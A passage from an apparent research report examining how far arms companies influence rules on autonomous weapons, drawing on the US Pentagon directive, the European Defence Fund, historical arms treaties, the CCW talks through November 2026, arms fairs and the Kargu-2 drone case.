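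Annual reviews may matter more than any single revision. Companies generally know sooner than officials what the next generation of software can do, so each year they can argue, sometimes correctly, that some limit is out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be obsolete within six months (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was not especially worried about another one, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, was more concerned and warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, or to accidents that lead to the United States losing its bases in allied countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

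Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the other direction with a draft defense bill that would write the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon track failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of this language to a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

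Arms companies concentrate their donations on this committee and its counterpart in the House. If donations bought looser limits, this committee would be among the least likely to tighten them, yet its draft does. The industry still lost little. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and would have them tested by an office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds. A contractor would probably accept more paperwork in exchange for a much larger market. This suggests that legislators can want both more weapons and stricter rules, and that donations may increase support for buying weapons without preventing stricter rules.

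### The European Defence Fund

Arms companies helped design the European Defence Fund, which supports joint research and weapons development. The fund is a large change in policy, because the European Union once could not use its common budget for military purposes. In 2015 the European Commission convened a "Group of Personalities" on defense research that included the heads of Airbus, BAE Systems, MBDA and Saab alongside politicians and researchers. In 2016 the group proposed that the EU spend €3.5 billion on defense research between 2021 and 2027. Governments and the European Parliament later approved a fund of about €8 billion, with roughly €2.7 billion for research and the rest for development.

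This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the history of the American directive. Companies that stood to receive the money helped propose the amount, and they got most of what they asked for. But the Commission had already suggested paying for military research in 2013, and Russia's seizure of Crimea the following year gave governments their own reason to agree. The companies therefore probably affected the size and design of the fund more than the decision to create it.

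Yet the regulation that created the fund bars support for lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people. The European Parliament, which had called for an international ban in 2018, pressed for the exclusion. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group. *Contested views* (Badell and Schmitt, 2022) credits the group with helping to end a deadlock over definitions in UN talks. It also reports that France, one of Europe's largest arms producers, had earlier been the only EU country to object to the word "meaningful", which it thought imprecise.

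The exclusion shows that industry had not simply captured the fund, but it is narrow. It covers only attacks on people, so a drone that hunts tanks on its own may still qualify for funding, and it permits work on defenses against autonomous weapons. Badell and Schmitt also point out that member states can still pay for excluded weapons from their national budgets. The exclusion did little harm to most companies, which may be why they did not stop it.

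### The need for industry's knowledge

Defenders of these arrangements reply that governments cannot write sensible rules without the people who build the technology. Few officials have trained a large AI model or tested a drone under jamming. A rule written without engineering knowledge might demand something impossible, such as a complete explanation of every decision a neural network makes, or permit something dangerous because nobody who wrote it knew how the software fails. The Defense Innovation Board's principles are a fair example of useful advice from people with commercial ties. Excluding everyone with such ties would exclude much of the world's expertise in AI.

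The reply justifies asking companies for facts, but advisers are often asked for judgments too. The commission's case against a treaty depended heavily on a forecast that Russia and China would cheat. That forecast may have been right, but running a cloud business gives a person no special insight into Russian or Chinese intentions. Similarly, engineers can estimate the risk to civilians from a faster weapon, but their employers have no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the speed is worth that risk.

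Governments can also get technical knowledge from people with less to gain. The United States pays for national laboratories and independent research centers, and its armed forces have ranges where they can test companies' claims. These are imperfect substitutes for frontier labs, which know things about their newest models that no one else knows. But the less a government spends on its own testing, the more it has to rely on what suppliers tell it. The proposed cut to the Pentagon's testing office would increase companies' influence even if they never lobbied for the cut.

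### Influence over money and over limits

The evidence suggests that industry shapes spending policy. Arms companies helped set the size of the European fund, and investors value connections to the Pentagon. Committee members who receive the industry's donations preserve programs that the armed services want to cancel. Threats still explain much of the overall level of spending, and each piece of this evidence has another possible explanation. Taken together, however, the evidence makes it hard to believe that companies merely fill government orders.

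The evidence on written limits better fits the view that governments lead. The United States opposed a treaty before the commission gave its advice, and the directive's main requirements stayed in place through a decade in which the industry's stake in autonomy grew enormously. Where outsiders did change the wording, they mostly added restrictions. Companies might still be able to loosen limits, but they may not have tried very hard because the existing ones already let them sell nearly everything they made.

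That makes the rewrite Trump ordered a better test than the 2023 revision, since companies now have finished products that a stricter or looser text would affect. If the Pentagon dropped one of the two senior reviews, or extended the exemptions for defensive weapons to attack drones, the cause would be easier to judge by finding out who proposed the change and when. A company's proposal from before the June order would support the view that industry shapes the rules. If the idea first appeared in a commander's request from the Pacific, the state-led view would be the better explanation, even if drone makers welcomed the change.

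## Whether arms makers decide what governments accept in treaties

Arms makers have more reason to fight treaties than directives, because a treaty can end the market for a weapon, while a directive changes how one army may use it. If arms makers can decide a government's position on any rule, there should be examples in the history of treaties on gas, warships, mines and cluster bombs. Companies opposed some of these treaties and supported others, and governments often disagreed with them.

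### The gas treaty that the Senate shelved

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. It took effect in 1928 and had 146 parties by April 2025, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025). The United States initiated the drafting and signed the protocol, but did not become a party until 1975.

The Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which had made gas during the First World War and feared for its future in peacetime, opposed the Geneva Protocol. So did the American Chemical Society, the largest association of American chemists. At least 500 of its members had served in the wartime gas program. In August 1925 more than a thousand chemists at the society's meeting in Los Angeles called the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety, according to a cable in Papers Past, an archive of New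 Zealand newspapers. The society then lobbied every senator. According to Meselson's *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, opponents also formed a large lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, solely to prevent ratification. Supporters had no comparable organization, although General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, wrote a letter in favor.

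When the Senate debated the protocol in December 1926, James Wadsworth, who chaired its military committee, argued that gas had been "the least cruel of any" weapon in the war. After a few days the administration gave up without a vote. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, attributes this to lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry.

An earlier vote gives this explanation some support. In March 1922 the Senate voted 72 to 0 for a treaty that prohibited gas in the same language, although the treaty never took effect because France objected to a clause on submarines. Opponents had only seven weeks to organize between the signing of that treaty and the vote, whereas in 1926 they had had eighteen months. The industry's interests had probably not changed much in four years, but by then it had an organized campaign on its side.

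Other circumstances had changed too. The United States had hosted the 1922 conference and put a senator in its delegation, but the League of Nations, which it had refused to join, convened the conference that produced the protocol. Meselson quotes an American diplomat who later judged that the country was by then retreating into isolationism and feared any treaty from Geneva. President Calvin Coolidge did little to help, and did not mention the protocol in his annual message to Congress two days before the debate.

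It is also unclear how much of the opposition was commercial. The Chemical Warfare Service was part of the government, and later in the decade its budget was only about $1.2 million a year, too little to matter much to a company like DuPont. Chemical makers gained more from the prospect of gas warfare than from gas sales. After the war, they told Congress that a country without dye factories could not make gas in the next war, and in 1922 they won high tariffs on imported dyes. A treaty that made gas seem unthinkable would have weakened their argument for those tariffs.

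The lobby kept the United States out of the protocol for almost fifty years but had less effect on what American forces did. Every administration between the wars supported the protocol. President Franklin Roosevelt declared that the country would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, and American forces did not use it in the Second World War. In Vietnam they used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale, and American officials argued that the protocol covered neither. Ratification might have made this argument harder to defend, though Britain had ratified the protocol and still came to argue that it did not cover one common tear gas.

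### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers and smaller warships, but reached no agreement. Two years later William Shearer, a publicist, sued three American shipbuilders, Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, for $257,655 in back pay. According to Time's *National Affairs*, he said he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference.

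The companies stood to gain if the conference failed, because a low limit on cruisers would have reduced their orders. Their executives admitted to much less than Shearer alleged. Clinton Bardo, president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation, testified that the companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all and had never authorized him to enter the controversy over cruisers, according to a report in Papers Past. Time puts the figure at $25,000, which may cover only his work at the conference.

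Shearer retreated under oath, testifying that no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail and that he did not claim to have broken them up (Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*). Drew Pearson, a journalist who had covered the conference, took him more seriously. He told the Senate that Shearer had often been with the naval experts and seemed to be a real influence against goodwill between Britain and America (Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal*, 1929).

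The conference would probably have failed even without him. The American navy had few overseas bases and wanted large cruisers with eight-inch guns, while the British navy wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them smaller, to guard its trade routes. In 1930, with new leaders in both countries, the two governments settled the question in London, and the Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9. Shipbuilders still wanted to sell cruisers, but the Depression had given governments a strong reason to save money, and the scandal may have discouraged the companies from lobbying.

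Shearer also took credit for helping to win ship orders. In March 1929 he wrote to the president of Newport News that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of a bill for fifteen cruisers (Papers Past's *American Shipbuilders*). He was hoping to be paid, which gave him reason to exaggerate. The bill did pass, and it was worth more to the shipbuilders than a failed conference that left the Navy free to build ships but did not fund any.

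The government resented the interference. Shearer testified that Bardo had told him Secretary of State Frank Kellogg had ordered Bethlehem to drop Shearer or face the reopening of a $15 million lawsuit (Taranaki Daily News' *Navy Propaganda Inquiry* (1929)). This is hearsay from an angry former employee, but a government that buys a company's ships and can sue it has the power to make such a demand. In September 1929, President Herbert Hoover publicly condemned contractors who "secretly attempt to influence public opinion or public officials" in favor of larger armaments.

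### Chemical makers who wanted a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, it also lets international inspectors into civilian plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, supported the treaty despite these inspections. It spent years advising negotiators on how to inspect a plant without exposing its trade secrets, and then campaigned for ratification.

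The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention largely for commercial reasons. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The companies also wanted to avoid being linked to a weapon that earned them almost nothing and could ruin their reputations. In 1990 two of them, Mobay and Occidental, refused to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve-gas shells.

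The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. According to the encyclopedia article *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, senators overrode concerns from the chemical industry. This was not true of the large producers, though opponents did argue that inspections would burden smaller companies. The Senate also attached a condition that protected trade secrets by forbidding inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

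The association's support probably helped. All 26 votes against the treaty came from Republicans, whose party split almost evenly, and Republican senators would have found it easier to reject a treaty that business opposed. But the government had mostly decided to give up chemical weapons before the vote. Congress ordered the destruction of the old stockpile in 1985, and President George H. W. Bush promised in 1991 to renounce chemical weapons entirely once the treaty took effect. The companies helped a treaty that the government already wanted, so their success is weak evidence that they could have changed its position.

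Chemical makers earned very little from gas in either 1926 or 1997. They opposed the treaty debated in 1926, which threatened a useful argument for tariffs, but supported the one debated in 1997, when staying out threatened their exports. If this is typical, a company's view of a treaty may depend less on what it earns from the weapon than on how the treaty affects the rest of its business. That matters for AI companies because most of their customers are civilians.

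### Pressure on the makers of mines and cluster bombs

Campaigners against antipersonnel mines pressured suppliers as well as governments. In 1997 Human Rights Watch listed 47 American companies that had made mines or parts for them. Seventeen promised to stop, including Motorola, which had made electronic components. Alliant Techsystems, one of the largest contractors, refused.

Despite these promises, the United States did not join the mine ban treaty that other governments signed that December. The military had insisted on exceptions for mines in Korea and for antipersonnel mines packaged with antitank mines. President Bill Clinton sought both, and the other governments refused. Alliant made some of the mixed systems, so it stood to gain from the second exception, but the generals' objections are enough to explain the decision not to join.

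Italy did the opposite, although its companies had been among the world's largest mine exporters. Its parliament banned production in October 1997, and the government signed the treaty. Some workers at Valsella, a leading manufacturer, had joined the campaign. Italy's decision is good evidence that a producing country can give up a weapon its companies sell. However, a mine could cost as little as three dollars, so the ban did very little harm to the Italian arms industry as a whole. A ban on armed drones would cost the industry much more.

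A cluster bomb scatters smaller explosives over a wide area, and those that fail to go off can kill civilians years later. More than a hundred countries have joined a 2008 convention against cluster munitions, but the United States has not. The last American manufacturer was Textron, whose Sensor Fuzed Weapon released 40 small warheads that each searched for a vehicle's heat and fired at it. The weapon was arguably autonomous by the ICRC's definition, but campaigners objected to it mainly as a cluster bomb.

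In May 2016 the Obama administration held up deliveries of these bombs to Saudi Arabia, which had used them in Yemen. In June the House of Representatives rejected a ban on such sales by 216 votes to 204. Textron announced in August that it would stop making the weapon, citing falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales difficult to approve. Some investment funds also refused to own shares in makers of cluster munitions. The treaty had thus helped to make the American weapon hard to sell, even though the United States had rejected it.

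The US military still considered cluster munitions acceptable after Textron stopped making them. In 2017 the Pentagon abandoned a plan to stop using most of its older cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States sent some to Ukraine. In 2025 the Pentagon reportedly ordered new cluster shells from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. When a supplier leaves the market, a government that still wants the weapon can use its stockpile and later find another supplier.

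The cluster munitions convention also exempts some weapons made in its member states. A munition is exempt if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shells, which each drop two warheads that search for a vehicle, meet these criteria. France, Germany and Sweden could therefore join the convention without giving up these shells. Their armies had bought the shells and wanted to keep them, so the exemption may reflect military demand more than manufacturers' influence.

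The exemption treats a warhead's ability to find its own target as a safeguard, since a warhead that looks for a vehicle is less likely to hit a civilian at random. Similarly, Bode and colleagues report that in the CCW talks the United States has stressed the possible humanitarian benefits of more autonomy in weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include similar exemptions, and companies may find it easier to influence their wording than a government's decision to sign.

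### The return of the antipersonnel mine

The five countries that moved to leave the mine ban in 2025 had no makers of antipersonnel mines to protect, but new business followed the decision. The defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving in March 2025. In December, Reuters reported that Poland would start making antipersonnel mines again, and that the state-owned manufacturer Belma hoped to raise its total mine output from about 100,000 a year to as many as 1.2 million.

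Belma may have discussed this with officials before March, since it is owned by the Polish state. But one small manufacturer is unlikely to have persuaded four governments to leave a treaty, especially when Russia had invaded Ukraine, which borders Poland. Finland followed in April. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty, so the Russian threat did not lead every neighbor to leave.

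Commercial interest may matter more later. If the danger from Russia recedes and someone proposes rejoining the treaty, Belma and its workers will have a reason to object that hardly anyone in Poland had in 2024. A government can thus create a lobby through a decision it made for its own reasons.

### A statistical study of who supports a ban

Comparing many countries should help narrow down the explanations that single cases leave open. Ondřej Rosendorf made such a comparison in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), when about 30 countries wanted a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. His data are cross-sectional, so they don't show how countries' positions changed over time. He suggests that states favor preventive limits when they lack the capacity or incentive to develop the new weapon.

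He finds that countries with greater financial and technological capacities are less likely to support a ban. Countries with a strong humanitarian orientation are more likely to support one, as are those most involved in certain existing arms control agreements. Democracies and autocracies are both less likely to support a ban than the mixed regimes between them, which gives reason to doubt that public opinion in democracies will produce a treaty by itself.

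The results Rosendorf highlights do not include an effect of the arms industry. A country's financial and technological capacity is only a rough proxy for the industry's influence, because rich countries with advanced technology usually have both armies that could use autonomous weapons and companies that could sell them. South Korea, for example, would fit the pattern equally well whether its arms makers had lobbied against a ban or its generals were worried about North Korea.

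The small number of supporters also limits how many factors such a study can tell apart. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each variable, so 30 supporters would allow about three variables. A better test of commercial influence would include the size of each country's arms industry as a separate variable.

Pakistan is a useful case for Rosendorf's explanation. In 2013 it became one of the first countries to call for a ban, although it has an arms industry and a hostile neighbor, India. India was likely to develop the weapons sooner, so a ban would have restricted Pakistan less than India. A threat may therefore push a country toward a treaty or away from one, depending on whether the country or its rival is ahead in developing the weapons.

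Rosendorf doubted that the countries that matter most would join a ban. He writes in his conclusion that getting Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States to take part will be "exceedingly difficult" if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. A reader quoted this passage on Altmetric, a site that tracks discussion of research.

### The talks in Geneva to November 2026

In 1995 the CCW's members banned a new weapon, lasers designed to blind people permanently, after the United States had gone from opposing a ban to helping lead the effort for a narrow one. That autumn the Pentagon canceled a rifle-mounted laser that a Lockheed subsidiary was developing. The company's interest in selling the laser evidently did not decide the American position. The military could accept the ban because the treaty still allowed lasers for finding ranges, guiding bombs and disabling sensors.

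Autonomous weapons have proved much harder to regulate by treaty. CCW members began informal discussions in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts, which has met since 2017. In 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States made clear that they would not support negotiating a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*. In 2019, members agreed on eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026.

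They missed that date. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026, with a mandate for the experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

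Supporters of binding rules were in the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes them as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of them might still object to a specific text. The number is nevertheless much higher than when about 30 countries wanted a ban, partly because a binding instrument could regulate some weapons without prohibiting them all.

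The majority could not prevail because the CCW decides by consensus. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says one of the most common criticisms of the talks is that a few participants can block progress. The rule also makes it easier for a company to stop a treaty, because it would need to persuade only one of 128 governments to object, provided that government was willing to take the blame. Supporters of the mine ban avoided this problem in the 1990s by negotiating outside the CCW, in a forum where a two-thirds majority could decide. Bode and colleagues think a similar process could work for autonomous weapons, even without China, Russia and the United States.

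*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) attributes the great powers' reluctance to accept binding rules to their rivalry and their wish to keep their military advantage and status. The timing partly supports this. The four countries that refused treaty talks in 2018 were still resisting binding rules in 2026. Anduril was about a year old in 2018, and the venture boom in defense had barely started, so the boom cannot have caused the original refusal. But all four countries already had older arms companies, so the timing does not rule out those companies' influence.

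American policy became less friendly to the talks. In 2023 the United States voted for the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but in November 2025 it voted against a later one. Between the two votes Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and his administration is hostile to many kinds of international regulation. The later resolution also went further toward negotiations. Drone makers had gained considerable access to the government by then, but the vote alone doesn't show whether they used that access to oppose the resolution.

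### Arms exporters on both sides

Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes the opponents of binding rules as big arms-producing nations such as the United States, Russia and Israel. This is accurate, but it leaves out the big producers that support such rules. The ten countries that SIPRI estimates exported the most arms in 2020–24 were divided over the issue.

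| Exporter | Share of world arms exports, 2020–24 | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | Preferred voluntary norms and opposed a treaty mandate |
| France | 9.6% | Joined the October 2026 call for a mandate to negotiate, then favored a document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Russia | 7.8% | Opposed a treaty mandate |
| China | 5.9% | Supports a ban on a very narrow class of weapons |
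| Germany | 5.6% | Joined the October call, then preferred an "international instrument" |
| Italy | 4.8% | Joined the October call |
| Britain | 3.6% | Resisted binding rules |
| Israel | 3.1% | Resisted binding rules |
| Spain | 3.0% | Called for a binding instrument in 2023, with Portugal and Latin American governments |
| South Korea | 2.2% | Resisted binding rules |

The five exporters that resisted binding rules accounted for about 60 percent of world arms exports, and the four that had called for negotiations or a binding instrument accounted for 23 percent. But the United States made up most of the first figure. The other four resisting countries accounted for 16.7 percent, less than the four that had called for negotiations or a binding instrument. A large arms industry evidently does not commit a government to opposing a treaty, though it may make the government's support less firm,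 as the later French and German positions suggest.

Total exports are an imperfect measure of what a country would lose under a treaty on autonomous weapons. France sells mainly fighter aircraft, ships and missiles, most of which the treaty would not restrict. Israel depends more on loitering munitions, and Turkey, which also resisted binding rules, depends more on drones. If we could count only sales of weapons that a treaty might restrict, the commercial explanation would probably look stronger. Commercial motives would still be hard to separate from the threats these countries face. Israel, for example, became good at making such weapons partly through its wars.

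Germany is a more informative case because its position changed. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration that would not be legally binding. By October 2026 both had joined the call for a mandate to negotiate. During those nine years Germany acquired a substantial military AI industry, including Helsing, and Russia invaded Ukraine. Under both the commercial explanation and the state-interest view, we would expect Germany to become more wary of binding rules. Instead, its government moved toward them, although by the end of the conference it was again cautious about the word "binding". Domestic politics and the wish to work with other European governments may explain the change better than either view.

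### What companies have done about the talks

The most visible actions by companies have favored limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch counts private companies among those that have endorsed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and heads of robotics companies have signed open letters. Arms makers that oppose a treaty have little reason to sign public statements, since they can rely on a few governments to block the treaty.

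Jurist and Geo News reports on the November conference mention governments, campaigners and the ICRC, but no arms company. This is weak evidence that companies did not try to influence it, because a manufacturer would probably speak to its own country's defense ministry months earlier, and reports from the conference would probably miss that meeting. Similarly, newspapers in 1927 did not report who was paying Shearer.

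Estonia shows more clearly how commercial interests can enter a national position. Idarand (2023), writing for a Tallinn think tank in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, points out that many Estonian companies work on military robots, loitering munitions and swarms, and that international rules, possibly including a ban, would affect them. A small country can reasonably treat a successful industry as a national interest, particularly if it also needs the products to defend itself against Russia. But then the state interest that is supposed to explain its position already includes the industry's interests, without any company having to lobby for them.

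Even a binding treaty might not restrict some of the largest AI suppliers. SIPRI notes that the description of autonomous weapons in the experts' working text would not cover decision-support systems, such as software Israel has reportedly used to propose targets in Gaza. Palantir and the frontier labs sell mainly software of this kind. As long as the text excludes it, they have less reason than drone makers to oppose a treaty, and may even prefer one that restricts drones but not their own products. They would have much more at stake if, in 2027 or 2028, governments proposed including decision support.

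## What trade fairs do to ideas of acceptable autonomy

Arms fairs are trade shows, closed to the public, where companies display weapons to military buyers. Manufacturers usually meet in private with the officials who write requirements and rules for weapons, but at fairs they meet in front of thousands of people. Officers from about a hundred countries see the same weapons and hear the same claims about them within a few days, so a fair could affect treaties and doctrine even though nobody negotiates or writes them there.

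### What happens at an arms fair

Governments and industry run the fairs together. A private company, Clarion Events, organizes DSEI in London with the British government's arms export agency, according to Shewan's *The DSEI arms fair* (2025), written for a scientists' group that protests against the event. The organizer of Eurosatory in Paris belongs to GICAT, the trade association of the French land-weapons industry. In Abu Dhabi the state-owned ADNEC Group runs IDEX and its naval counterpart, NAVDEX, with the defense ministry and the Tawazun Council, which buys weapons for the Emirati armed forces. Companies pay for their stands, and some also sponsor the fairs. The technology firm DXC sponsored DSEI, according to the fair's *2025 Post Event Report* (2025).

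Most of the figures below come from organizers and host governments, which tend to announce records. These sources are Healey's *Defence Secretary's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech* (2025), the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025), Aletihad's *IDEX and NAVDEX 2025 conclude with total of Dh25.15 billion in deals* (2025), Eurosatory (2026) and the Saudi arms industry authority, GAMI (2026). The number of delegations at DSEI comes from the trade magazine Aviation & Defence Universe (2025).

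| Fair | Size | Governments' part |
|---|---|---|
| DSEI, London, September 2025 | More than 1,600 exhibitors and nearly 50,000 people | 170 foreign delegations; ministers gave the opening and closing speeches |
| IDEX and NAVDEX, Abu Dhabi, February 2025 | 206,073 visitors | The president was patron, and the state buyer announced 55 deals worth about $6.85 billion |
| Eurosatory, Paris, June 2026 | 2,633 exhibitors and 59,972 industry visitors | 440 delegations from 95 countries, and 20 defense ministers |
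| World Defense Show, Riyadh, February 2026 | 1,486 exhibitors and 137,000 visitors | 513 delegations from 121 countries |

Ten years earlier, Eurosatory 2016 had 212 delegations from 94 countries. Delegations have since doubled in number while the number of countries has hardly changed, so each government is apparently sending more groups, unless the organizers now count delegations differently. Visitor numbers rose by only about 5 percent.

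The host state is often a seller too, and a government that hopes to export drones has a reason to present them as normal. The Emirati state company EDGE won about 42 percent of the contracts by value at IDEX 2025, according to Al Defaiya's *IDEX & NAVDEX 2025 Conclude with Total Deals of US$6.85 Billion* (2025). In *Andy Start speech at DSEI*, Start, a senior procurement official, said Britain wants to double its arms exports to £28 billion a year by 2035.

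Military speeches and sales pitches share one program. At DSEI in 2023, the head of the British Army spoke about how it would spend £41 billion on equipment over ten years. The same program included a session on British and Japanese technology sponsored by Fujitsu, and sessions on AI involving Oracle, IBM and Palantir, according to *What the arms fair tells us about new militarism* by ForcesWatch, a British group that opposes military influence on civilian life. ForcesWatch also notes that "lethal" and "warfighter" had become favorite words. In 2025 one of Britain's military commands had its own stand, according to the government's *‘Always On’* (2025). The Defence Academy's *Defence Security and Equipment International* thanks people for talking to its staff at the fair. The academy teaches officers from more than fifty countries, so its presence suggests that some of those who teach doctrine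 attend.

### How a fair could change norms

A fair shows officials what their rivals can buy. Bode and Watts (2023) report in a post on the ICRC's blog that fewer than ten states produced loitering munitions in 2017 and nearly 24 did by mid-2022. UMEX, an Abu Dhabi fair for unmanned and autonomous systems, had 390 exhibitors in January 2026, 82 percent more than in 2024, according to Gulf News' *37,878 visitors attend UMEX and SimTEX 2026 in a record-breaking edition* (2026). An officer who sees loitering munitions on Turkish, Israeli, Russian and American stands may conclude that every army will soon have them, and that a limit would restrict only those who obey it. Exaggerated claims about these drones can alarm the officer as much as true ones.

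Fairs also supply words for describing weapons. Dunn, in *Inside London's festival for the arms industry*, a New Statesman report on DSEI 2025, found exhibitors calling a military robot a "four-legged force multiplier" and guided missiles "payload solutions". These euphemisms are easy to spot, and the loose use of "autonomous" for weapons whose targets a person still chooses probably matters more. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) collects makers' descriptions of 24 loitering munitions. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but adds that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The Polish WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for targets that someone has already selected.

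If officers learn to call these drones fully autonomous, the phrase no longer marks the step that treaty supporters want to regulate. An army could then believe it had used fully autonomous weapons for years without trouble. Soldiers also use "autonomous" loosely for reasons other than marketing. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, partly because Ukraine has no official definition of autonomy.

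Exhibitors also advertise that their weapons have been used in war. Jill Gibbon, an artist who studies arms fairs, wrote in The Conversation that "combat-tested" drones hung from the ceiling above "battle-proven" missiles at DSEI in 2023. Buyers have good reason to prefer weapons that have worked under fire. But sellers can call a weapon "combat-proven" because it worked, even if its use was unlawful or poorly supervised. The first army to let a drone choose its own targets would face most of the criticism, and later customers could buy the same drone as a proven product. Fairs would then be one of the places where use in war becomes a norm, as Bode's theory predicts.

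### Fieldwork at the fairs

Gibbon has visited arms fairs since 2007, dressing as a defense consultant to get in. She draws what she sees and keeps the catalogues and gifts. In a Russian catalogue she kept from IDEX in 2017, the publisher wrote that the war in Syria had shown Russian weapons "to the best advantage" and added to the industry's orders. At DSEI in 2021, she heard Britain's defense secretary, Ben Wallace, promise exhibitors that the government was making export licenses easier to get.

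Few outsiders have watched the fairs for as long as Gibbon, and the material she collected is good evidence of how companies sell, but much weaker evidence of what buyers think. She writes that she is not an expert on arms production, and at a Lockheed Martin stand she asked no questions for fear of giving herself away. Without a VIP pass, she could not reach the upper floors of the BAE Systems stand, where the more important conversations presumably took place. She also opposes the trade and chooses what to draw, so another visitor might have formed a different impression.

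SIPRI's *Arms marketing, militarization and symbolic representation* describes a research project on how companies at trade fairs present threats and the weapons meant to counter them, with a focus on gender in marketing. SIPRI called the fairs "relatively understudied" and has since archived the project. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze's work on Anduril's and Palantir's videos deals more directly with autonomy, but it also covers what companies present, not what officers do afterward.

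### The Kargu-2 before and after Libya

STM, which the Turkish state founded in 1991, introduced the Kargu-2 at a trade fair. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) describes it as a small attack drone with "autonomous or manual modes" and algorithms that could detect and classify vehicles and people. The following year, STM was selling it as an "Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone" that offered "joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit", according to text reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018).

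These phrases suggest a drone that picks its own targets, but they aren't quite a claim that it does. In a 2018 video, STM advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget" after a person had chosen the location by entering the target's coordinates. The video also showed the software detecting a parked pickup truck, which the drone then struck.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, made the Kargu-2 drone famous with one paragraph of a report more than 500 pages long. In March 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government attacked retreating troops of their rival, Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted the troops down, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. That describes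 the weapons' programming but doesn't establish whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone in that mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people.

STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, replied that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, also denied the allegation, but his argument in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* was that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Such a procedure limits what soldiers may do with a drone, not what the drone can do, and the panel had written about Libyan forces, not Turkish ones.

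STM later emphasized the operator. Its 2021 brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, presents autonomy as a navigation aid and describes strikes as following "the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its language but not the technology, and that the UN report likely prompted the change. They inferred this from the timing because they could not inspect the drone.

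STM had already toned down its text before the UN panel reported. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), a copy of that text from November 2020, drops "Autonomous" from the product's name and replaces "joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit" with "tracking moving targets". However, the company still promised an "autonomous and precise hit" and both modes. The UN report therefore explains the new emphasis on the operator better than the whole retreat from the word "autonomous".

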